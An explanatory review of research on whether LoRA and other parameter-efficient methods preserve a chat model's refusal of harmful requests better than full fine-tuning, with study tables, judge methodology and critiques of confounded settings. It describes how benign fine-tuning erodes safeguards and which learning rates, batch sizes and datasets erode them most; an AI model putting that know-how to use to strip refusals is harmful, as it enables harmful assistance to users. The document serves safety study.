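# Does parameter-efficient fine-tuning protect a model's safety better than full fine-tuning?

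## What are full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and what does losing safety mean?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a large language model to new tasks by training a small number of parameters while the model's own weights stay frozen. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Developers adopted PEFT mainly to save memory and storage. Both methods can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. It is not obvious whether training fewer parameters reduces this loss of safety.

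### Aligned models and benign fine-tuning

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers that determine this computation are called weights, and most of the models discussed here have several billion of them. Pretraining on large amounts of text sets the weights so that the model continues text well, but this does not make it helpful or harmless. Developers therefore train it further, typically on examples of instructions with good answers and on human judgments of which answers are better. The result is an aligned chat model, which follows ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Declining is called refusal, and a refusal is usually a short stock sentence. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so training that changes the model's computation can change refusal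 too.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of a given set of answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change of weights Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, sᵢ for the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction), uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the wanted answer. The training program works through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the wanted answers become more likely. No term in the expression refers to refusal. If a change of weights improves the fit to the examples and also makes refusals rarer, nothing in the objective counts against it.

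Benign fine-tuning is further training of this kind on ordinary data, with no harmful content and no intent to weaken safety. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how it can weaken safety anyway in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it answered, "I can't fulfill that request." After they trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, it began a numbered plan in response to the same request. When they gave the original model the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused.

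Training on one dataset undid the refusal and training on the other did not, though neither dataset contains examples that present robbing banks as acceptable. Both cases used parameter-efficient training, so PEFT clearly does not make a model immune to losing safety. One request chosen for illustration cannot show whether PEFT reduces the loss of safety.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, Δθ has one entry for every weight in the model, so each adapted version is a complete new model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, each saved copy took up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) set out to solve this problem in *LoRA*. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), cut the part that differs between tasks to about 35 megabytes in one configuration.

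LoRA works on one weight matrix at a time. Let W be a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two small trained matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the aligned model. Gradient updates then change only A and B, which together make up the adapter.

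A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% as many as the matrix. The share for the whole model is usually lower because most users attach adapters to only some of the matrices.

Although LoRA trains few parameters, the product BA can change all 16.8 million entries of W at once. The rank limits how many independent directions the matrix's output can shift along. A reduces the 4096 numbers of an incoming vector to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4096, so there are at most 16 such directions. The rank does not limit how far the output shifts along them. Raising r loosens the restriction, and Hu and colleagues note that LoRA on all weight matrices, with the biases also trained, roughly recovers the expressiveness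 of full fine-tuning once r reaches the rank of the original matrices.

The scaling factor α/r multiplies the update before it is added to the frozen weights. Cao and colleagues used α = 32 and r = 16, which doubles the update. According to Hu and colleagues, changing α when training with Adam, the usual training algorithm, has about the same effect as changing the learning rate (the size of each training step). Researchers also choose the target modules, the matrices that receive adapters. The models are Transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block, where a token draws information from other tokens, and an MLP or feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, mostly two of the four in each layer. Other researchers adapt all of them. Readers therefore can't tell from "LoRA" in a paper's title which matrices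 the training could change.

### Other parameter-efficient methods

The oldest method compared here inserts new layers. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) placed two small modules in each Transformer layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. Each module compresses a token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and expands the vector again. Training changes only these modules, the layer-normalisation parameters and a final classification layer.

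Despite its name, LLaMA-Adapter is closer to prefix tuning, described below, than to adapters. *LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds trained vectors to the upper layers of a frozen LLaMA model, where the attention blocks process them like extra tokens. A trained gate, which starts at zero, controls how strongly these vectors affect the model. The method trains 1.2 million parameters for a model with 7 billion.

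IA3 trains three vectors in each layer to rescale the model's activations (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*). The vectors multiply the keys and values in the attention block and the inner activations of the feed-forward block, element by element. They start as all ones, so the model is unchanged at first, and its own weights stay frozen throughout.

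Three more methods train an artificial context for the model. Li and Liang (2021) introduced one of them, prefix tuning, in *Prefix-Tuning*. It trains a short run of vectors placed before the input at every layer and keeps the model itself frozen. Later tokens attend to these vectors as if they were words, although they need not correspond to any real word.

Prompt tuning, introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), is a simpler version of prefix tuning. It also freezes the model, but it trains vectors only at the input, where words first become numbers, rather than at every layer. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024) also separates prefix tuning from prompt tuning and P-tuning on this basis.

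P-tuning also trains vectors at the input. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) produce these vectors with a small additional network and can place them between parts of the input as well as in front of it. The method is parameter-efficient only when the model stays frozen, as it did in their tests of factual knowledge. In their tests of language understanding, they trained the model along with the vectors.

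Most of the safety evidence concerns LoRA, which is also the most common parameter-efficient method in practice. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found it in 48,007 of 49,982 adapter configuration files on the model repository Hugging Face.

All these methods leave the original weights frozen, so anyone who removes the adapter gets the aligned model back. Houlsby and colleagues made a similar point about ordinary tasks, writing that a model with frozen shared parameters "has perfect memory of previous tasks". With the adapter in place, however, the answers come from the frozen weights and the trained parameters together, and the trained parameters can override the frozen weights. Freezing the weights may still help preserve safety, but checking this requires testing the model's behaviour with the adapter in place.

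### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers nearly always send a fixed list of harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and examine the answers. There are usually too many answers for people to read (Cao and colleagues had 42,048), so a second model or a classifier, called the judge, labels them.

Cao and colleagues gave their judge four labels: refusal, deflection (a lecture or a harmless alternative), compliance and incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests whose responses are labeled "compliance". Partial help counts as compliance, even with a disclaimer.

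Qi and colleagues instead graded how harmful each answer was. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. Models with the same score can have different rates. For example, a model that refuses half the requests outright and fully answers the other half has a score of 3 and a rate of 50%, while a model whose answers are all rated 3 has a rate of zero.

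The term "attack success rate" comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around refusal. There it means the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Many papers on fine-tuning kept the name. Benign fine-tuning has no attacker, so in that setting the rate is the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as successfully answered. Depending on the judge, that can be close to harmful compliance or to a harmfulness rate. In some papers the judge is just a list of stock refusal phrases, and any answer that contains none of them counts as a success.

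These measures can give different results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied two judges to the same models after training on Alpaca. One detects whether the model complied, and the other, Meta's Llama Guard 3, is a classifier that flags unsafe content. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and still say nothing dangerous. For the smallest model, with one billion parameters, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

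Judges also make mistakes, and fine-tuning can cause more of them. When the same researchers trained Qwen models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some versions began answering every prompt, including harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe, so the measurement counted a lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety.

Judges may be less reliable on answers from one training method than on answers from the other, which would complicate a comparison of the two. Cao and colleagues ran two judges over all their answers, and the results show some sign of this. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from seven chat models and their LoRA fine-tunes, but on 93.3% after full fine-tuning, where the text was less fluent. Harmful compliance also varied by chance between runs that differed only in their random seed, which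 sets details such as the order of the examples. The difference was typically 5 percentage points, and in one case 26. A gap of a few points between one LoRA run and one full run is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

### Why percentages do not carry over between studies

A model's measured safety depends heavily on the test, as three studies of Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning show. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests (two of 288). Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 requests from other collections, with Llama Guard as judge, and found that 5.11% of its answers were harmful. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports 30% compliance on a list of 50 prompts. Some collections contain blunt requests that nearly every aligned model refuses, while others contain borderline ones, and judges also differ in which answers they count as harmful.

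We therefore can't tell which method is safer by comparing a LoRA result of 10% in one paper with a full fine-tuning result of 20% in another. Subtracting each study's own starting value helps but isn't enough, because even the direction of the change can depend on the requests used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K made it much less harmful than before on one collection of requests and more harmful on another. Reliable comparisons come from studies in which the same researchers trained the same aligned model on the same data by both methods, then used one set of requests and one judge.

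### Two forms of the question

Even such a comparison can be after two different things.

The practical question is whether an aligned model loses less safety with a PEFT method such as LoRA than with full fine-tuning when each is run with the settings people normally use for it. This question treats the usual settings as part of each method, so it does not matter why one comes out ahead.

The other form of the question is whether parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces safety less than full fine-tuning when both methods have learned the task equally well. Suppose a model fine-tuned with LoRA complies with 10% of harmful requests and solves 50% of the new task's test problems, while the same model after full fine-tuning complies with 30% and solves 65%. LoRA does better on the first form of the question. The second remains unanswered, because full fine-tuning might also have left harmful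 compliance at 10% if it had stopped earlier, when the model solved 50% of the problems. In that case the protection would come from training less, not from freezing the weights.

The worry is realistic, because a comparison can easily favour whichever method has the better settings, and using the same learning rate for both does not train them equally. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, training a text classifier to recognise unsafe prompts. In a first test, full fine-tuning scored about two points above LoRA. With a separate learning rate selected for each method on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, a difference too small to matter. These scores measure accuracy, not refusal, but there is no reason to think refusal is less sensitive to the same settings.

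Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety studies should therefore set a target for task performance and compare safety at that point, which they say studies often don't do. Most work on benign fine-tuning uses Alpaca, which has no standard test of how well a model has learned it. GSM8K has one because its problems have right answers, but fine-tuning on it left refusal intact in the bank-robbery example. The data that most reliably weaken refusal are therefore among the hardest to use for showing that two methods have learned equally well.

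## What did the first comparison find in 2023?

The first direct comparison of full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) on harmless data is in an appendix to a paper by Qi and colleagues. Their main experiments found that full fine-tuning made models less safe, and they then checked whether PEFT did too. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, on Alpaca in four ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning. All three PEFT methods produced a less safe model than full fine-tuning. But the training settings also differed, and another table in the paper indicates that those differences account for most of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

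### The four training runs

Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, with answers written by an older OpenAI model. To imitate a developer who takes no precautions, Qi and colleagues searched it for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 examples related to safety. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which reused the dataset, reports that 50,098 remained. Safety examples can help a model keep refusing harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues trained another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the filtered data plus 250 safety examples, its harmfulness rate was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them.

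Each run on Llama-2 lasted one epoch, or one pass through the training data. The researchers then sent each model their 330 harmful requests, with the system prompt they had used in training. They set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable next token, which removed almost all randomness from the answers.

GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the usage policy and a written scale. A refusal scored 1, a warning or some general, theoretical information scored 2, and only an answer that fulfilled the request without deviation scored 5. To check these scores, four of the researchers rated 400 answers themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4 was moderate on the five-point scale (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and strong when they only separated harmful answers from harmless ones (0.79). All 400 answers came from versions of GPT-3.5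 Turbo, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4 judged the four Llama-2 models equally well.

The last column below converts the harmfulness rates back into numbers of answers.

| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmfulness score | Harmfulness rate | Answers rated 5, of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.05 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.79 | 16.1% | 53 |
| LoRA | 2.18 | 25.2% | 83 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 2.38 | 26.4% | 87 |
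| Prefix tuning | 2.20 | 24.8% | 82 |

The three PEFT methods are only five answers apart, although they work quite differently. Full fine-tuning is about 30 answers below them.

The methods ranked differently when the training data was harmful. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did nearly equal damage, with harmfulness rates of 80.0% and 80.6% on one dataset and 72.1% and 67.3% on another. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning did less. Because LLaMA-Adapter had the highest rate of the four methods on Alpaca but one of the two lowest on harmful data, it is hard to treat either result as a fixed property of the method.

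### Batch size and learning rate

For the Alpaca runs, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for each method. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size (the number of examples averaged over for each weight update) of 128. LoRA used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 16. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning both used a learning rate of 10⁻² and a batch size of 16.

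Every PEFT run used a batch size of 16, while the full fine-tuning run used 128. With 50,000 examples, one epoch takes 3,125 steps at batch size 16 and about 390 at 128, so the PEFT models went through eight times as many updates as the fully fine-tuned model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the batch size.

Another experiment in the paper helps separate them. Qi and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning on Alpaca, again for one epoch, with four batch sizes and two learning rates. Each cell gives the harmfulness score followed by the rate.

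| Full fine-tuning | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.18; 23.6% | 2.05; 20.6% | 1.82; 15.8% | 1.79; 16.1% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28; 46.4% | 2.73; 37.9% | 2.52; 31.5% | 2.60; 34.2% |

At the recommended learning rate and a batch size of 16, full fine-tuning scored 2.18, the same as LoRA. GPT-4 gave a 5 to 78 of the fully fine-tuned model's answers and 83 of the LoRA model's. Changing only the batch size had reduced the gap between the two methods from 30 answers to 5.

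The remaining five answers are too few to interpret. Cao and colleagues found a typical gap of 5 percentage points between random seeds, which would be about 16 answers out of 330. They used a different measure and different models, but Qi and colleagues list only one result for each setting, so their tables give no better estimate of the noise. The one hint of noise in their grid is that, at the higher learning rate, halving the batch size from 128 to 64 lowered the number of answers rated 5 by nine, although smaller batches otherwise tended to raise it.

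The learning rate mattered even more. Raising it for full fine-tuning reversed the ranking, with the same model, data and test. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, all four full fine-tuning runs had lower harmfulness rates than any of the PEFT methods. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, all four had higher rates than any PEFT method, including the run at batch size 128, which took only about 390 steps. The worst run reached 46.4%, or 153 answers, nearly twice the LoRA figure.

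The run at batch size 16 is still not a fair match for LoRA, because the learning rates differ by a factor of five. Setting them equal would not help much, since LoRA's learning rate applies to the small matrices A and B, while that of full fine-tuning applies to the weights themselves. Qi and colleagues also varied the settings only for full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these tables how LoRA would have done at batch size 128. Its result might have been well below 25.2%, and LoRA could even have looked safer than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

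### Why a smaller batch might do more damage

The paper suggests an explanation for the grid's results, which is that high learning rates and small batches may produce larger and less stable updates that move the model further from its aligned state. But a smaller batch both increases the number of steps per epoch and makes each step's direction noisier, because the gradient is averaged over fewer examples.

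Another result in the paper suggests that the number of steps does not fully explain the differences in harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues also continued full fine-tuning for three and five epochs at the recommended settings. The harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. Five epochs at batch size 128 take about 1,950 steps, while one epoch at batch size 32 takes about 1,560, yet the longer run had the lower rate (13.0% against 20.6%).

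Training for more epochs adds steps by repeating the same examples. Qi and colleagues suspect that this made the model overfit, or learn the training examples too closely, which left it worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. A lower rate of harmful answers after five epochs would then partly reflect a less capable model. Their results therefore show that batch size matters, but not whether the extra steps or the noisier updates that come with smaller batches are responsible.

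Hsu and colleagues nearly repeated the LoRA run. They trained the same model on the same data, with rank-8 adapters on the attention query and value projections and half the learning rate. They used a batch size of 5 for five epochs, or about 50,000 steps, 16 times as many as in the 2023 run. The harmfulness score rose from 1.058 to 2.25, close to the earlier 2.18 despite the additional steps. They did not report full fine-tuning on Alpaca, so their experiment doesn't show which method is safer.

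They also applied a keyword judge, which only looks for stock refusal phrases. By that measure the attack success rate rose from 3.03% to 86.67%. But the average score was only 2.25 on the five-point scale, so many of the answers must have lacked a refusal phrase without being very harmful. Qi and colleagues also used a keyword judge on their fully fine-tuned Alpaca model and got 5.2%. That figure can't be compared directly with LoRA's 86.67%, because it comes from a different collection of requests, the public set AdvBench. On the 330 requests, GPT-4 had given the same fully fine-tuned model a harmfulness rate of 16.1%.

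### What the comparison supports

The finding that PEFT did not prevent the loss of safety holds up well. The original model fully complied with 1 of 330 harmful requests, while each PEFT version complied with more than 80. Neither freezing the original weights nor training very few parameters was enough to protect safety. LLaMA-Adapter, which trains very few parameters, had the highest harmfulness rate of the four methods.

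The results don't support the conclusion that PEFT is worse than full fine-tuning, because the two methods were run with different settings, and partly matching those settings removes most of the difference in harmfulness. A developer who followed the official recipes in 2023 would still have got a safer model from full fine-tuning, at least with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Alpaca. But a developer who kept the recommended learning rate and chose a batch size of 16 would have lost nearly all of that advantage.

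Even the practical result rests on limited evidence. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on two other harmless datasets, Dolly (instructions and answers written by Databricks employees) and LLaVA-Instruct (conversations about images), but they used only full fine-tuning. The harmfulness rate rose to 12.1% with Dolly and 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct. They couldn't compare the two methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo either, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers choose only the number of epochs. For LoRA, the appendix gives the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs but not the rank or the target modules, so other researchers can't repeat the run exactly.

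It is also unclear whether the four Llama-2 models learned the same amount from Alpaca. Qi and colleagues tested general ability with MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, but they list scores only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after training on Alpaca. They had expected a drop because the model's original training was better than anything Alpaca could add, and they used the dataset only as a stand-in for harmless data in general. If a model can get worse at conversation by learning Alpaca well, a general ability score is a poor way to check whether two models have learned it equally well.

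### How later papers cite the result

Qi and colleagues concluded that all three PEFT methods suffered from "similar safety degradation problems". They noted that the size of the increase varied "somewhat" between methods, but they did not claim that PEFT was worse. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, so later work often cites it under that year.

Some later papers keep to this modest reading. Hsu and colleagues cite the 2023 comparison, along with other studies, as evidence that safety declines under full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) cites it as evidence that both full fine-tuning and LoRA damage safety, without ranking them.

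Taraghi and colleagues go further and write that, according to the 2023 paper, some PEFT methods "may be even more disruptive" than full fine-tuning. This matches the table of the four Alpaca runs, and "may" is suitably cautious. But the sentence omits that full fine-tuning used a batch size eight times as large, so someone who reads only that sentence will probably attribute the difference to the methods.

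In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame much of the reported loss of safety on poor choices of learning rate, batch size and related training settings. In their tests, LoRA damaged safety less than full fine-tuning with default settings. Cao and colleagues later also found that LoRA did less damage, whereas the 2023 comparison had found that it did more.

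## What have direct comparisons found since?

Comparisons published since 2023 still conflict on which method is safer. In the largest, by Cao and colleagues, LoRA damaged safety much less than full fine-tuning did. The smaller ones include one that also favours LoRA, one that favours full fine-tuning and one that is practically a tie. All of them are side experiments in papers about something else, such as a new way to set up adapters or a filter for harmful requests. That may be why some researchers ran only one seed, left out settings or didn't check how well the models had learned the task.

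### Instruction data

Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on three instruction datasets: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming tasks). Each run took 200 steps with a batch size of 8, for a total of 1,600 examples. Three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset gave 18 LoRA models and 18 fully fine-tuned ones. Both methods used the same batch size and number of steps, unlike in the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues.

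The learning rates still differed, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. The LoRA adapters had rank 16 and were applied only to the four attention matrices in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 13.6 million trainable parameters, or 0.17% of the model. Full fine-tuning could change all 8 billion weights, including those in the MLP blocks, which had no LoRA adapters.

The researchers then sent each model 288 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Before fine-tuning, Llama had complied with 2 of them and Qwen with 9. The table shows the percentage they complied with after fine-tuning, for each of the three seeds and on average.

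| Model and data | LoRA, by seed | LoRA, mean | Full, by seed | Full, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 59.0; 34.4; 47.2 | 46.9 | 73.6; 81.2; 83.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 57.6; 34.0; 44.1 | 45.2 | 68.8; 53.5; 84.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Code-Alpaca | 38.2; 42.7; 35.8 | 38.9 | 78.8; 79.9; 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 24.7; 26.4; 25.7 | 25.6 | 44.4; 44.4; 52.8 | 47.2 |
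| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 24.7; 32.3; 27.8 | 28.3 | 49.3; 40.6; 49.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Alpaca | 33.7; 28.1; 23.3 | 28.4 | 70.8; 54.5; 61.1 | 62.1 |

Full fine-tuning did more damage on every dataset, by 18 to 40 points on average. Qwen models complied with 23.3–33.7% of the requests after LoRA and 40.6–70.8% after full fine-tuning. For Llama, the ranges overlap slightly, at 34.0–59.0% and 53.5–84.4%, because one fully fine-tuned Dolly model was much safer than the other two. Those three Dolly models differ only in their seed, but their rates span 31 points, more than any comparable set of three LoRA models in the study. Even so, a gap that appears in both models and on all three datasets is very unlikely to be due to chance.

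The judge is a more serious worry, because the two judges disagreed on nearly 7% of the fully fine-tuned models' less fluent answers, far more than for LoRA. But the choice of judge hardly affects the ranking. The average gap between the methods is 32 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen with the main judge, and 33 and 23 with the second. Even if the main judge had wrongly counted every disputed answer as compliance, the average for full fine-tuning would fall by less than 7 points.

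Both judges could still make the same mistake. They counted partial help as compliance, and each model could write at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The percentages therefore show how often a model started to help, and some of the less fluent answers may have been useless in practice.

The gap could also exist because full fine-tuning learned more in 200 steps than LoRA did. Cao and colleagues measured some of their LoRA models during training, using one seed per model and dataset. In the 22 runs that ended with clearly weaker refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. Since most of the rise came early, more steps might not have raised LoRA's harmful compliance to the level of full fine-tuning. However, LoRA's learning rate also fell during each run, which would itself slow the rise. The researchers saved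 no intermediate versions of the fully fine-tuned models and did not report how well any model had learned its dataset, so their results can't show which method is safer for the same amount of learning.

The study also limited full fine-tuning to instruction data. It used LoRA on two narrower datasets as well, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Llama and Qwen kept almost all of their refusal behavior after that training, complying with 0.3% to 3.8% of harmful requests. The study doesn't show whether full fine-tuning on school mathematics would be just as harmless. If it were, the choice of method would matter mainly to developers who train on general instructions.

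The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. LoRA training on Code-Alpaca raised Ministral-8B's harmful compliance from 24.3% to between 77.4% and 91.7%, as high as Llama's after full fine-tuning. After the same LoRA training, Qwen3-32B's rate was 13.9–16.7%. Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned only two models, both with about 8 billion parameters, so the size of LoRA's advantage in other models is unknown.

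For developers using these fairly ordinary settings, the result clearly favours LoRA. It fits less well with the 2023 comparison, in which matching the batch size brought the two methods almost level on Llama-2. The studies differ in their models, number of steps (3,125 and 200) and learning rate for LoRA, which Cao and colleagues set twice as high. A higher rate should make LoRA look worse, so it does not explain why LoRA did better.

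### A task with a measure of success

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, chose a task on which they could measure learning. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Samsum, a set of 14,732 conversations with short summaries. They scored the model's summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. To test safety, they gave the model the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the answers from 1 to 5.

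Both methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, so each run took about 115 steps. The LoRA adapters had rank 128 and 320 million trainable parameters, the number you get by adapting every attention and MLP matrix. This is nearly 5% of the model, and over 20 times as many as Cao and colleagues trained in Llama.

The original model gave 4 answers rated 5, a harmfulness rate of 1.2%. After full fine-tuning the number was 18 (5.5%), and after LoRA it was 8 (2.4%). The two fine-tuned models summarised about equally well, with ROUGE-1 scores of 51.4 for full fine-tuning and 50.3 for LoRA, up from 24.1 for the original model. LoRA achieved 96% of full fine-tuning's improvement on the task and added 4 harmful answers, compared with 14 for full fine-tuning.

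This is weak evidence that LoRA is safer even when both methods learn the task equally well. Luo and colleagues ran only one seed, and the two models differ by just ten harmful answers. If a coin toss decided which model gave each of the 26 harmful answers, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time. Differences between seeds would add to that uncertainty.

The equal learning rates are a second problem, because most researchers give LoRA a higher rate than full fine-tuning. For example, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) uses 3 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning of Llama and Qwen models. Luo and colleagues gave LoRA a tenth of the rate that Cao and colleagues used, so their LoRA training may have changed the model very little.

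The similar ROUGE-1 scores don't rule this out. Luo and colleagues suspect that summarisation is so simple that nearly every method can reach its best score within one epoch. Full fine-tuning may have reached its best score early in the epoch, and the remaining steps may have weakened refusal further without improving the summaries. Testing both models at several points during training would have shown whether this happened.

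#### The same adapters with different starting values

Luo and colleagues also tested several variants of LoRA that have the same rank and number of trainable parameters and differ only in the adapter's initial values. PiSSA starts from the largest singular components of the original matrix, roughly the directions in which that matrix has the strongest effect, to speed up training.

CorDA chooses its starting directions from data and has two modes. One uses examples of the new task to speed up learning. The other uses examples of knowledge the model should keep, and starts from the directions that matter least for those examples. Here, the second mode used 256 harmful questions with refusals.

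SC-LoRA, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, combines both aims. They first ran 256 Samsum examples and 256 harmful questions with refusals through the aligned model and recorded the output vectors of each linear layer. From these they computed two covariance matrices, Cov₊ for the summaries and Cov₋ for the refusals, which describe the directions in which the outputs are large. They then took the weighted difference

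ΔCov = (1 − β)Cov₊ − βCov₋

and kept the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where r is the rank. These directions carry much of the signal for summarising and little of the signal for refusing, and a higher β gives more weight to avoiding the latter. If the eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix Q, the adapter starts with B = Q and A = QᵀW. To leave the model's initial behaviour unchanged, the researchers subtract this starting product BA from the frozen matrix W.

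| Llama-2-7b-Chat on Samsum | Trained parameters | Answers rated 5, of 330 | Harmfulness score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 4 | 1.100 | 24.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6,738 million | 18 | 1.364 | 51.41 |
| LoRA | 320 million | 8 | 1.176 | 50.32 |
| PiSSA | 320 million | 14 | 1.252 | 51.87 |
| CorDA, for faster learning | 320 million | 11 | 1.209 | 44.61 |
| CorDA, for keeping knowledge | 320 million | 2 | 1.106 | 50.89 |
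| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 320 million | 6 | 1.161 | 52.54 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.7 | 320 million | 6 | 1.148 | 52.07 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 320 million | 0 | 1.097 | 51.67 |

The number of trained parameters can't explain these results, since seven runs with the same number produced anywhere from 0 to 14 answers rated 5. PiSSA lost most of plain LoRA's safety advantage over full fine-tuning. It also learned the task slightly better than plain LoRA, which fits the suspicion that LoRA looked safer because it had trained less. CorDA's fast-learning mode doesn't fit that explanation, because it wrote the worst summaries of any fine-tuned model but still gave more harmful answers than plain LoRA. With a single seed and such small counts, the order of LoRA, CorDA and PiSSA may be partly due to chance.

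The adapters that kept safety best all started from directions chosen using refusals. The best version of SC-LoRA gave no answers rated 5, whereas the original model gave some, and it summarised as well as full fine-tuning. This is encouraging for building safer adapters, but it doesn't show that adapters are safer in themselves, because plain LoRA has no information about refusal unless a developer supplies it.

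Removing an ordinary LoRA adapter restores the aligned model. These variants move part of the original matrix into the adapter, so to recover the aligned model, the developer has to keep the adapter's starting values and add them back after removing it.

### Where LoRA was not safer

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *HyperSafe*. They built a small network that runs beside a fine-tuned model and catches harmful requests. To test whether a network made for a LoRA model would also work for a fully fine-tuned one, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct both ways on four sets of questions with short, fixed answers. They tested safety with 700 prompts from the public collection BeaverTails, and a moderation model labelled the answers as harmful or not. Before fine-tuning, 4.0% of the answers were harmful.

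| Training data | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, full | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 87.2% | 87.2% | 18.6% | 8.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 81.7% | 81.1% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| ARC (school science) | 86.5% | 86.8% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 87.8% | 87.5% | 40.0% | 31.4% |
| Average | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.8% | 14.6% |

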